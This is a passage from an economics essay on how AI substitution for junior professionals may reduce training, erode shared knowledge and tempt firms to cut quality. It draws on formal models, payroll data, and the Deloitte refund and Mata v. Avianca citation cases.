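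With a ratio of 6, AI makes training more profitable because trained lawyers produce more and the firm keeps the increase until the training ends. With a ratio of 1.25, the junior produces a lot from the first day but is fully trained in a little over two years and can then leave. A firm that needed $1.2 million from each junior to cover onboarding costs would have trained juniors before AI but would now stop. Garicano warns that the risk is greatest where these costs are high.

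In Garicano and Rayo's model, a ratio above e guarantees that training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below e, training can still be at least as profitable if AI has also raised the output of the people at the top enough. In this example, AI has made trained lawyers 50% more productive, so training stays at least as profitable as before until AI alone produces about $424,000 a year, a ratio of 1.41.

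The calculation counts everything the junior produces as a benefit to the firm. If the firm could get the AI's $480,000 without hiring anyone, only the junior's extra output would count, and training would be worth about $110,000 to the firm instead of $1.07 million.

Shorter training is good for the juniors who still get it. In the model, knowledge can pass from expert to novice instantly, and experts prolong training only to get more work from the novice, so a junior who becomes a full lawyer in two years instead of ten gains eight years of full earnings. Real lawyers need time to learn, however fast the firm is willing to teach, so the firm might have to keep teaching long after the junior's work stopped covering the cost.

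### Fewer places with the best experts

The next generation could be less skilled even if every junior found a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Novices learn by working beside an expert and become exactly as skilled as that expert. Each expert who runs a project needs more than one novice, so there are too few novices for all the experts, and only the better experts get any. Because each of these experts passes on their skill to several novices, average skill rises from one generation to the next.

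If each project has N units of routine work and machines do I of them, an expert hires N − I novices. In the long run, output grows each generation by a factor of

(N − I)^θ

where θ is higher when exceptionally skilled experts are more common. Ide's illustration sets N to 2.7, I to 1 and θ to 0.5. Each expert then hires 1.7 novices, so the best 59 of every 100 experts train the whole next generation, and output grows by 30% per generation.

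Now AI takes over another half unit of routine work, and each expert needs only 1.2 novices. All the novices still have jobs, but they learn from the best 83 experts instead of the best 59. The ten best experts train 12 novices instead of 17, and the other five learn from less skilled experts. Growth falls to 9.5% per generation.

Output rises immediately, because machines do the work twice as well as novices did and because the novices who move let more experts run projects. The slower growth then eats up the gain:

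| Generations after the change | Output compared with no further automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | About the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

Ide's discount factor suggests that a generation lasts ten years, so automation would help for about 30 years before it did harm. Even when future output is discounted by 4% a year, the extra automation lowers the total by more than a sixth. The size of the loss depends on made-up values. A society that cared less about the distant future would count the same change as a gain.

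The best experts automate too much because novices can't pay them enough for training. Many novices would pay to work for a top expert, but wages can't fall below zero. The expert therefore compares the machine with a free or nearly free novice and ignores most of what the novice would have learned. Ide cites McKinsey, which accepts 0.6% of applicants, as a sign that many more people want these places than can get them. But firms also reject applicants to select the most able, so the figure doesn't show how much people would pay for the training.

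AI could also let more juniors learn from the best experts. A partner who runs ten projects with three juniors on each has 30 juniors. If AI replaces one junior on each project and saves the partner enough time to run 20 projects, 40 juniors will learn from that partner, and growth will speed up.

That requires a large saving of time. If supervising three juniors takes three hours and the AI needs no supervision, replacing one junior saves a third of the partner's time. The partner can then run 15 projects with the same 30 juniors. If the partner has to check the AI's work, there is time for fewer projects. For the number of juniors to rise, AI also has to make the remaining juniors' work quicker to supervise, perhaps by catching their mistakes before the partner sees them. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI points to fewer juniors per expert.

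New technology can also create junior work. Spreadsheets took over clerks' arithmetic but gave junior analysts data to clean and formulas to audit. In an extension of the model, automating tasks from which juniors learn nothing does not harm their learning, so a firm that has AI format its slides but still takes juniors to client meetings may lose little.

No study has yet tracked whether AI moves juniors to weaker mentors. Ide cites press reports that graduates are going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Ide also cites research from other settings showing that a first job can affect a career for years. For example, economists who graduated in a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and later published less.

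Ide's mechanism also depends on novices learning only from the expert they work for. The customer service assistant trained on the best agents' chats suggested those agents' methods to novices who had never worked beside them. If AI can spread expertise this way, it matters less which expert a novice works for. Ide raises this possibility but leaves it out of the main model.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

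Some of what professionals learn helps people they never meet. A programmer who solves a rare bug may post the solution on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, where thousands of others can find it. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask what happens to this shared knowledge when AI fixes the bug instead.

In their model, a good decision takes both general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of the case at hand, such as one patient's symptoms. People produce some of each when they work on their own cases. When deciding how hard to work, they consider the benefit of understanding their own case but not the general knowledge they add, which benefits everyone who comes later. If AI advises them on the case, they put in less effort and add less to general knowledge, even though their own decisions get better at first.

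Shared knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. Written with simpler symbols, the model's rule is

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + E) + D

where X measures how accurate shared knowledge is, E is what this generation's effort adds and D is how fast the world changes. If D is 0.1 and each generation adds 5, shared knowledge stays at 5. If AI reduces the addition to 2 and it stays there, knowledge falls to about 3.6 and stops. A collapse to zero therefore requires effort to go on falling as knowledge falls.

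Effort keeps falling in this model because people need general knowledge to make use of the facts of a case. A doctor who doesn't know how diseases work gains nothing by examining the patient more carefully. How far effort falls depends on its elasticity, the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it drops by 1%.

Whether scarce shared knowledge recovers or shrinks towards zero depends on whether the elasticity of effort with respect to its reward is below or above 4. If knowledge is already scarce and then halves, keeping it at the new level takes only a quarter as much effort as before, while the reward for effort falls by a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of 2). With an elasticity of 4, effort falls by the fourth power of that factor, to a quarter of its previous level, which is just enough to maintain the remaining knowledge. Effort falls further if the elasticity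 is higher, so knowledge keeps shrinking. If the elasticity is lower, people still do more than enough to maintain knowledge, and it recovers.

When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI still reduces society's general knowledge but doesn't eliminate it. When the elasticity is above 4 and the AI is below a certain accuracy, a society keeps its general knowledge if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses all of it. Above that accuracy, every society eventually loses it all. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that AI advice can be too accurate for society's good, and that regulators might want to make it less accurate.

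Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the elasticity, which measures how strongly people's effort responds to the reward. An elasticity above 4 means that a 10% cut in the reward would make people reduce their effort by more than a third. Acemoglu and colleagues expect a weaker response where professional standards require a minimum of learning, as medical training does. A collapse therefore seems less likely in licensed professions than in fields where anyone can practise.

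In the main model, AI itself also adds nothing to general knowledge, although Acemoglu and colleagues mention how much it has helped scientists design new proteins. In an extension where AI produces some general knowledge, the worst outcome is a low level of knowledge rather than none.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins raises a different objection, pointing out that everyone in the model is alike and lives for a single period. The model has no older experts who teach because they care about their students, their profession or their reputation, and who would keep teaching however AI changed the reward for solving their own cases. Robbins compares these experts to grandmothers, who use decades of experience to help their dependents survive. In every human population studied, roughly a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still economically productive.

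Even a few such experts would keep shared knowledge from falling to zero. Suppose D is still 0.1, everyone else gives up, and older experts add 0.5 per generation, a tenth of what the whole population used to add. Shared knowledge then settles at 2, down from 5.

Robbins's objection holds only if there are always older experts. If firms stop training juniors now, fewer people will have the knowledge to pass on in 30 years. Acemoglu's model leaves out these older experts, and Garicano and Rayo's model shows how firms could stop training their replacements.

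The closest thing to a real test is Stack Overflow. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) reports that programmers posted more than 200,000 new questions a month there in 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before ChatGPT but sped up afterwards. It shows that people have largely stopped adding to one shared store of knowledge, but not that programmers know less. Many of the missing questions may already have had answers.

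### What payroll data show

If AI has made training juniors less worthwhile, firms should be hiring fewer of them. The best-known evidence comes from the records of ADP, which handles payroll for one in six American workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses these records to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations. In data through July 2025, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

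The 19% is the gap in young people's employment between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of their jobs that AI has destroyed. If employment in the less exposed occupations had stayed flat, the same fall in the more exposed ones would have produced a gap of 11%.

Several findings are consistent with AI doing the work juniors used to do. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Employment fell in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on tacit knowledge.

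The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates. Higher rates are the most obvious rival explanation, since they rose sharply in 2022 and made it more expensive for firms to expand, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. It also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, which hired heavily during the pandemic, and when they account for remote work.

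Brynjolfsson and colleagues are still cautious about blaming AI for the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before many people used AI. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. When they also allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the direction of the results stays the same, but the results depend more on the method of calculation.

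Tucker's work, described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), also has a timing problem. It found that hiring of young people in AI-exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT came out, but firms can hardly have redesigned junior jobs that quickly. After adjustments, some of the decline also seems to have started before the release.

Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms instead of occupations. Ide reports that they found firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to those that didn't, with no effect on senior employment. Comparing firms can address some explanations that comparing occupations can't, such as a rise in interest rates, which affects adopters and non-adopters alike. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a firm that wants to cut its wage bill may both buy AI and stop hiring graduates.

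Other studies have had different results. Ide cites one by Johnston and Makridis that found gains in employment and pay for younger American workers, and one from Denmark that found hardly any effect on earnings. In Brazil, AI seems to have displaced young workers in administrative jobs while helping those in production. According to Catrinescu, the OECD thinks language models have played a limited role in young people's difficulties, and the European Central Bank attributes the weakness in the euro area mainly to a cooling economy. But SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, says researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers in the US and the UK.

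Even if AI caused the whole gap, that wouldn't prove that firms train too few people, because a firm that needs less junior work will hire fewer juniors whether or not rivals can poach them. To find a training externality, researchers would have to show that firms turn away juniors whose training would have been worth more than it cost. They could check, for example, whether junior hiring has fallen further where trained workers can change employers more easily.

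If junior work has lost value and juniors still want the training, they should be willing to accept lower wages. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that base pay has hardly changed so far. This is weak evidence for the assumption that juniors can't take a large enough pay cut to fund their training, because wages are often slow to fall for other reasons.

A shortage of experts would take a long time to appear. Suppose experts train for five years and then work for 30, and firms start hiring 11% fewer juniors each year than before. The number of experts would not change for the first five years. It would be about 4% lower after 15 years and 11% lower only after 35. Whether this caused a shortage would depend on how much of the experts' work AI could do by then.

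### Employers that plan to hire more graduates

Some employers plan to hire more graduates. Catrinescu cites a spring 2026 survey by the US National Association of Colleges and Employers, in which the median plan was to hire 5.6% more people from the class of 2026. The previous autumn, the median plan was a 2.4% cut. These figures are plans, not actual hires, and they changed a lot in half a year. They also cover graduates entering all kinds of jobs, so hiring could still be falling in the occupations most exposed to AI.

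In May 2026, entry-level postings on the job site Indeed were 7.5% lower than a year earlier, while senior postings were 14.7% higher. Graduates also compete with experienced workers for the remaining entry-level jobs. People with more than ten years' experience were the largest group of applicants, at 30%.

Firms have good reasons to hire more juniors, since a beginner with AI can do work that used to need someone more experienced, at a much lower salary. In Catrinescu's own model, firms cut junior jobs at first. In every version where those jobs reach a low point, they reach it in 2027. AI then becomes able to do more of the senior work, and firms give that work to juniors who use AI. Juniors rise from 58% of the staff to 66% by 2035. These dates are guesses, because the model assumes how fast firms adopt AI and nobody has measured how fast AI becomes able to do senior work.

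In that model, juniors build senior judgement only by practising on work that AI can't do, and there is less of it every year. A firm whose juniors spend all day running AI systems could therefore hire more graduates than ever and still train nobody to replace its seniors. Catrinescu proposes that firms give juniors some of the work AI can't do and make them answerable for the result, which means taking that work away from people who would do it better.

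## When lower quality pays and when it costs more later

A firm that replaces professional work with worse AI work saves money immediately. The cost may come years later, when clients leave or the firm needs professionals it no longer employs. Economists were studying this trade-off long before AI, mostly by asking what stops a seller from quietly cutting quality.

### What a reputation is worth

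A consulting firm's clients often can't judge a report when they pay for it, but they can stop hiring the firm if the report turns out to be bad. Klein and Leffler (1981) asked in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* when this threat is enough to keep quality high. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality, that managers care only about money, and that when a firm cheats one customer, all the others hear of it.

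Even then, the threat of losing customers can fail to prevent cheating. If competition has pushed the price of good work down to its cost, a firm makes no profit on repeat customers, so it loses nothing by cheating them. Buyers who understand this will pay only for the quality they can check before they buy, and good work disappears from the market. Good work survives only if its price is far enough above cost that the profit on future sales exceeds the one-time gain from cheating.

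A firm also has more to lose if it has spent money on things it can't resell, such as advertising its name. By this reasoning, an old law firm has more reason to protect its quality than a start-up that could close and sell its computers.

Klein and Leffler found that some price will keep firms from cheating on quality, as long as cheating doesn't let a firm expand too much. The limit is an increase of 20 times its normal output at an interest rate of 5%, and ten times at 10%. A firm of human consultants could hardly grow that fast, but one that has AI write its reports might, if it could find enough buyers before news of the poor quality spread.

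### How long buyers take to notice

Suppose a firm makes a profit of $100,000 a year from good work. It switches to cheaper AI work, and its profit rises to $130,000 a year until buyers notice that the work is worse. Profit then falls permanently to $60,000 a year. Compared with its original profit, the firm makes $30,000 more a year before buyers notice and $40,000 less a year afterwards.

Let G be the yearly gain, L the yearly loss, r the discount rate and T the detection lag in years. In today's money,

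total gain = G × (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r

total loss = L × (1 + r)^−T / r

The gain is larger than the loss when

T > ln(1 + L/G) / ln(1 + r)

In this example L/G is 4/3, which gives these limits:

| Discount rate | The cut pays if buyers take longer than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17.4 years |
| 10% | 8.9 years |
| 15% | 6.1 years |
| 30% | 3.2 years |

If buyers notice after five years, the cut costs the firm about $135,000 in today's money at a discount rate of 10%, but at 30% it looks like a gain of about $37,000.

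Cheaper AI also makes the cut more tempting. If the yearly gain before buyers notice were $60,000 instead of $30,000, the cut would pay off at a 10% discount rate as long as buyers took more than 5.4 years to notice.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper published in revised form in 1983, calculated how much buyers have to pay to make cheating unprofitable. With a detection lag of T years, the price has to be at least

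C + ((1 + r)^T − 1) × (C − C₀)

where C is the cost of good work and C₀ is the cost of the lowest quality on sale. This is the same condition as in the example. The firm gains C − C₀ on every job by cheating, and once buyers notice, it loses the amount by which the price exceeds C.

A professional's report might cost $1,000 to produce and an AI report $170. At a 10% discount rate, buyers would have to pay $1,083 for the professional's report if they would notice a switch to the AI report within a year, and $1,507 if it would take them five years.

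Before AI, the cheapest alternative might have been a careless human-written report costing $600. With a five-year lag, a price of $1,244 would have been enough to keep the firm honest. Cheap AI thus raises the price of trustworthy professional work by $263, even though the work costs no more to produce. If buyers won't pay the extra, firms will stop providing such work.

Shapiro also considered faults that buyers may never discover. If buyers have a 90% chance each year of not learning the true quality, the necessary price is $1,830, and it rises without limit as that chance approaches 100%. Reputation therefore can't protect the quality of a pure credence good, whose quality buyers never learn, and they have to rely on liability, inspection or the professional's conscience.

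Neither model includes conscience, though many professionals would refuse to send out bad work no matter how long a client would take to notice. But managers who replace those professionals with AI also remove the people most likely to refuse.

### If AI improves before buyers notice

AI may become as good as the professionals before buyers notice any difference. In that case the later loss never comes, so L is zero and the formula gives a limit of zero years. Cutting quality is then more profitable than keeping the professionals forever.

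But a firm can also keep its professionals now and switch to AI once the AI is good enough. If that takes three years, the firm earns $100,000 a year until then and $130,000 a year afterward. If buyers notice nothing, a firm that switches today gains only an extra $30,000 a year for those three years, which is worth about $75,000 today at a 10% discount rate.

If buyers notice after two years and never come back, the firm that switched early is about $504,000 worse off than the one that waited. Switching early then pays off on average only if the chance that buyers notice in time is below about 13%.

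The result depends heavily on how forgiving buyers are. If they noticed the lower quality but returned as soon as the work improved, the firm would lose only one year of normal profit and still end up about $22,000 ahead of the firm that waited.

The savings of $130,000 a year may not last for either firm, because competitors can buy the same AI and lower their prices. The early years of savings matter more to a firm that expects such competition, but disappointed clients can also leave for a cheaper competitor.

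### Why managers may discount more heavily than owners

A firm's owners might want to discount later losses at 10% a year, but the managers who decide on quality may discount them more heavily. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed how this can happen even when investors are perfectly rational.

In Stein's model, managers can raise this year's profit at the expense of next year's in ways that investors can't see. One example is cutting spending on client service, since that spending builds loyalty but appears in the accounts as an ordinary operating cost. Money spent on reviewing reports or teaching juniors is similar. Investors can easily see a company cancel a new factory, but a company that reviews its work less carefully just seems to have become more efficient.

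Investors use this year's profit to forecast later profits. Suppose that when profit rises by a dollar, they raise their forecast for every later year by 25 cents. At a 10% discount rate, this adds $2.50 to the value of the company's shares. A manager who is about to sell 5% of their own shares gains 12.5 cents from the higher price, on top of the dollar of profit. The cost next year falls only on the 95% of shares that the manager keeps, and it is a year away. The manager will therefore give up as much as $1.30 next year for a dollar now:

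(1.10 / 0.95) × (1 + 0.05 × 0.25 / 0.10) ≈ 1.30

The manager thus acts as if the discount rate were 30% instead of 10%, although only a twentieth of the shares are for sale.

The investors in this model expect managers to inflate profits, and they value the shares accordingly. If one manager stopped, investors would still assume that the profits were inflated and would undervalue the company, so no manager has a reason to stop.

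Stein's calculation covers only profit that managers move from one year to the next. It doesn't show that they discount a loss five years away at 30% a year. A manager who expects to leave before then may ignore the loss, while one who owns shares they can't sell may care about it as much as any other owner.

Pressure from the stock market can also do good. The economist Michael Jensen argued that it stops managers from spending shareholders' money on projects that mainly benefit the managers. Stein accepts that it can have both effects. Cutting a layer of review raises this year's profit whether or not the layer was necessary, and an outsider may be unable to tell if it was.

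Managers admit to some of this behaviour. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and found that 78% would give up some economic value for smoother profits. To meet a profit target, 80% would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if the delay cost the company a little. In interviews, executives also described postponing or cancelling hiring.

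The survey included a hypothetical project with a return of 16% at a company with a 12% cost of capital. On average, executives said there was an 80% chance their company would take the project if it would still exactly meet analysts' profit forecast. The chance fell to 59% if taking the same project meant missing the forecast by ten cents a share.

Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, and their answers to hypothetical questions may differ from what they would actually do. Most thought they were right to make small or moderate sacrifices, given how harshly investors punish a missed target. One said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job". The survey is good evidence that managers will put off useful spending to meet a target, but it didn't cover whether they would risk the company's reputation.

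Figures from companies' conference calls suggest a smaller gap than the one between 10% and 30%. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, collected the rates that large companies say they use to judge investments. They averaged 3 percentage points above the companies' cost of capital, and the US gap grew from 3 points in 2002 to 5 in 2020. *Sticky Discount Rates* gives the example of the software company Intuit, which wanted a 15% return when its capital cost about 9% or 9.5%.

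In the reputation example, a manager using a 10% discount rate would cut quality if buyers took more than 8.9 years to notice. At 15%, the threshold falls to 6.1 years, but a firm whose clients notice within two or three years still wouldn't be tempted.

High rates also have causes other than short-sighted managers. Many companies kept the same rate for years while their cost of capital fell, and the gap between the two is larger at companies with little competition or unusual risks. A high rate can even discourage a firm from adopting AI if the firm has to pay for new systems now and gets the savings later.

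### Keeping a team and waiting

Replacing a dismissed team usually costs more than the team's old salaries. The firm has to find new people, pay them while they learn its clients and systems, and put up with their early mistakes. If nobody from the old team is left, the newcomers also have to work out things that a colleague could have told them.

Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that AI makes this loss easy to overlook. When the output looks the same as before, managers conclude that they have replaced the team's abilities, when they have replaced only its routine output. The paper offers no new data, but the Finnish company made a similar mistake about its accountants when it dropped its depreciation software.

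People the firm wanted to keep may also leave. Glassdoor's *Layoffs cast a long shadow* reports that layoffs were followed by a 26% rise in active disengagement and a 40% rise in the number of current employees looking for other jobs on Glassdoor. Key staff were especially likely to be looking. These figures cover layoffs for any reason, and a company in trouble might have lost good people anyway.

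High rebuilding costs make it valuable to wait before replacing a team with AI. Suppose a team costs $500,000 a year and an AI system that might replace it costs $100,000. The firm will know after a year whether the AI is good enough, and there is a 30% chance that it isn't. Rebuilding the team from nothing would cost $1.5 million.

If the firm dismisses everyone now, it saves $400,000 in the first year, but its expected cost of rebuilding the team is $450,000 (30% of $1.5 million). Keeping the team for the year is therefore $50,000 better on average, even though the AI will probably succeed. Dismissing everyone immediately makes sense only if the chance of needing them again is below about 27%.

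The firm may do better still by keeping part of the team. If it keeps two of the five people, and they can train newcomers, rebuilding might cost only $500,000. The firm then saves $200,000 in the first year against an expected rebuilding cost of $150,000, so on average it is $50,000 better off than if it kept everyone.

Waiting has value only if the firm learns something in the meantime. A year is long enough to find out whether AI can handle customer complaints, but it may be far too short to find out whether AI writes good ten-year contracts. In that case, a firm that waited a year would pay $400,000 and know little more than before.

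Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, model a firm that can't hire experts, because the work requires knowledge of that particular firm. Senior workers with AI earn the firm 30 per period. Juniors cost 3 and add nothing while the seniors are there. Seniors have a 7% chance of leaving in each period, and a junior who works without AI has a 35% chance of becoming ready to replace them.

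The firm does best if it keeps juniors in reserve and has them work without AI, since they learn a little more slowly with it. At a discount factor of 0.9, which Yang and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, a firm that starts with only seniors is worth:

| Policy | Value of the firm |
|---|---|
| Hire juniors now and keep them in reserve | 259 |
| Hire juniors only after the seniors have left | 251 |
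| Never hire juniors | 184 |

In this model, a firm that never trains replacements loses more than a quarter of its value, but having replacements ready before seniors leave is worth only about 3%. The benefit is small because seniors rarely leave and the firm can still earn something with juniors alone. A real firm might lose its clients while it had no seniors, which would make ready replacements much more valuable. But the model also assumes that juniors never leave for a competitor, and if they did, training them would be worth less to the firm.

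The numbers are made up, so a firm can't use them to decide how many juniors to keep. But they show that an employee can be worth paying even when AI already does everything the employee could do today.

Some employers seem to be keeping staff but changing their jobs. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer service leaders and found that 31% had made or were planning AI-related layoffs of frontline staff through early 2027, while 85% were expanding what human agents do. A company can be in both groups, and agents with more responsibilities may simply have more work.

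### Returns after job cuts

A survey by Gartner (2026) found no sign that replacing people with AI pays off quickly. In the third quarter of 2025, it surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue that were testing or using AI agents or other forms of automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions, and the share was nearly the same among companies with high, modest and negative returns on the technology.

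Gartner's survey is too weak to support its conclusion that job cuts "may create budget room, but they do not create return". It compares how many companies made cuts, so a company that let ten people go counts the same as one that let 3,000 go. Helen Poitevin, the Gartner analyst who presented the results, told Angelo that many of the cuts seemed to be small, one-time exercises. Small cuts could hardly have changed returns much in either direction.

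Companies also cut staff for opposite reasons. Suppose 80 of 100 companies with high returns cut jobs because AI was doing the work, and 80 of 100 with low returns cut jobs because they had wasted money on AI. The share of companies cutting jobs would be the same in both groups, even if the cuts in the first group were very profitable. Some companies may also have blamed AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

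Gartner's survey also came too early for respondents to have seen most of the harm from recent cuts. In the reputation example, profit is 30% higher until buyers notice, so a survey in those years would show that the cut had raised profit, even though one taken ten years later might show that it had been a disaster. Gartner's survey is therefore stronger evidence against large, quick gains than against slow losses.

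Poitevin says the highest returns went to companies that used AI to make workers more productive. This may be good advice, but well-run companies may both train their staff and choose better software. Gartner also sells advice on how to manage such changes.

Investors' reactions to AI-related layoffs provide some evidence about expected profits. *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes research on US public companies over the past five years, which found that share prices hardly moved on average when companies announced such layoffs. (The 90% comes from a separate Atlanta Fed study.) The reaction was negative or close to zero for more than half of the announcements, although some companies, such as the payments firm Block, saw large gains.

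A reaction near zero might mean investors expected the savings and the hidden costs to cancel out. It might also mean they had already guessed the layoffs were coming, or that good news about costs arrived with bad news about sales. Ma and colleagues found that some companies laid people off to free up money before investing in AI. Those cuts are weak evidence of whether AI can do the work.

The same research found the link between layoffs, worse attitudes to AI and lower productivity by comparing millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor with companies' financial results. Managers' optimism, measured in about 10,000 transcripts of investor calls, had no significant link with productivity.

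Ma infers that layoffs make employees resist AI, which cancels out the expected gains. Resistance is plausible, since few people will help improve a system that may replace them. But employees may also dislike AI because their company's AI is bad, in which case the bad AI would explain both the complaints and the low productivity.

Figures in Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) fit this second explanation. At companies whose leaders promised more than they delivered, 27.5% of AI-related reviews were negative, compared with 7.2% at companies that focused on making AI work. Glassdoor's own analysis found that only a quarter of the reviews that listed AI as a drawback also mentioned layoffs.

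A better study would follow similar teams for several years, with some keeping their professionals and others switching to AI. It would record how many people each team lost, how good the work was and how many clients came back. A company with many offices could run this study by choosing at random which offices switch first.

### Buyers who could not afford the old service

Lower-quality work can still benefit buyers. Some people have never been able to afford a lawyer, a translator or a consultant, and without AI they would go without the service.

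Suppose a professional charges $1,000 to review a lease. The review is worth $3,000 to each of 20 companies with complicated leases, but only $700 to each of 80 small shops, so the shops sign their leases without one. Then a firm offers an AI review for $200 that is worth $400 to any buyer. Each shop that buys it is $200 better off, or $16,000 for all 80. The 20 companies still prefer the professional, so nobody is worse off.

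A firm that openly sells cheaper AI reviews needn't worry about buyers noticing the lower quality, but it needs many more buyers. If it used to make a profit of $500 on each of 100 professional reviews and now makes $30 on each AI review, it has to sell 1,667 AI reviews to earn the same profit. A permanent move to lower quality therefore pays best where high prices have kept most potential buyers out.

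The result changes if the firm sells AI reviews as professional ones, so whether buyers know what they are getting matters as much as how good the AI is. A company that unknowingly pays $1,000 for an AI review loses $2,600 of value. If this happens to seven of the 20 companies, they lose $18,200 in total, more than all the shops together have gained.

Buyers may know that an AI review is cheap without knowing what it misses. A shop owner who understands that the AI sometimes overlooks a clause in a lease can decide whether to take that risk, but one who thinks it is nearly as good as a lawyer may sign a worse lease than if they had read it carefully themselves. Poor work can also harm people who didn't choose the service, such as a supplier who relies on a company's badly prepared accounts.

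Governments could ban the cheapest services, as licensing rules for lawyers and doctors partly do. In Shapiro's model, such a minimum standard helps some buyers and hurts others. If the cheapest report allowed costs $600 to produce instead of $170, a firm gains less by cheating, and the price needed to keep firms honest about professional work falls from $1,507 to $1,244 with a five-year lag. Buyers who want the best work save $263, but those who wanted only the $170 report have to pay more than three times as much or go without.

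A ban is easiest to defend where buyers can't judge the risk and a mistake could ruin them. It makes less sense for self-published novelists who would otherwise have no translation. Clear labels would help both kinds of buyer if they showed how often the service makes serious mistakes, not only that it uses AI.

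## What happens when poor quality is discovered

Sellers often don't know their own service's rate of serious mistakes, so they can't put it on a label for buyers. Someone else then has to notice a mistake and have a way to complain. The firm also needs a reason to fix it and people who still know how.

### From an academic's complaint to a refund

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released letters about Deloitte's welfare report under freedom-of-information rules, and they record most of these steps. The department learned of the errors in August 2025 from a journalist, who had heard about them from a welfare academic, evidently Chris Rudge. On the afternoon of 22 August, when the final report was seven weeks old, deputy secretary Tania Rishniw emailed Deloitte and asked for an answer by the end of the day.

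Rudge found up to 20 errors, according to The Republic's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. In at least one error in the journalist's enquiry, Deloitte had cited a real article under the wrong name to support a point about building the computer system in modules, but the article criticised excessive conditions on welfare. Someone had to know what the article argued to catch this, because checking that it existed would not have revealed the mismatch.

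Deloitte apologised and told the department that the errors were limited to badly transcribed references. On 2 September it told the Department of Finance that generative AI tools had summarised a court case, completed and formatted the citations, and probably contributed to the errors. Rishniw replied that nobody had told this to her department, which had agreed only to AI tools for analysing computer code. These letters are better evidence of how Deloitte used AI than NDTV's AI-generated summary, which mentioned its use only in early drafts.

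Rishniw asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11 because the department had agreed to pay it for a report of professional quality. Deloitte had also admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. CFO Dive reported that the contract was worth about A$440,000, so the refund was about 22% of the price.

The corrected report arrived on 26 September, five weeks after the complaint. Deloitte's own chief risk officer had directed the review that led to it. The firm's list of changes included no new test of the recommendations.

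The matter continued after the refund. The Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee's summary, *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025), lists the commissioning of the report and the use of AI in it among the topics for a hearing on 9 October. If a private company had found the same errors, it would have had no committee to raise them, and it would have had good reason to settle quietly.

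### Who pays for the fault

A refund returns part of the price, which may have little to do with the harm. If the government had acted on a bad recommendation, welfare recipients might have lost money, and they had no contract with Deloitte. The client's own claim is also limited, according to a notice in Deloitte's emails to the department, which says the firm's liability is limited by a scheme approved under Australia's professional standards law. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model relies on liability to keep experts honest, and a cap on liability weakens that incentive most when the harm is largest.

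If a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody will find invented references and demand a refund like Deloitte's, its expected loss from refunds is about A$9,760. It would spend no more than that on checking if the refund were all it could lose. But a firm that depends on government contracts could lose much more, which is probably why Deloitte repaid the money and brought in its chief risk officer to deal with the footnotes.

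Firms are less likely to pay for faults in judgement. If clients notice one such fault in five, complain about half of those and win compensation for half of the complaints, the firm pays for one fault in 20. Compensation would then have to be 20 times the harm to give the firm as much reason to prevent faults as its clients would like.

Courts are much better at catching invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, an injured passenger's lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the judge, who fined the passenger's two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The judge objected most to the fact that they stood by the decisions after the court had questioned them.

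Lawyers have opponents who are paid to find their mistakes, which few other professionals do. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI, which had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. Many involve people who represented themselves, so the total doesn't count only lawyers' mistakes. It also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contained AI text or how many invented citations went unnoticed.

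A fine for citing a made-up case gives lawyers a reason to look up every case they cite, which takes minutes, but little reason to spend an afternoon checking whether an AI draft left out the client's best argument. The client may lose without learning that there was a better argument, and an opponent who notices the omission has good reason not to mention it.

### Klarna's customers

People discover bad customer service sooner than bad advice, because customers usually know within a day or two whether their problem is solved.

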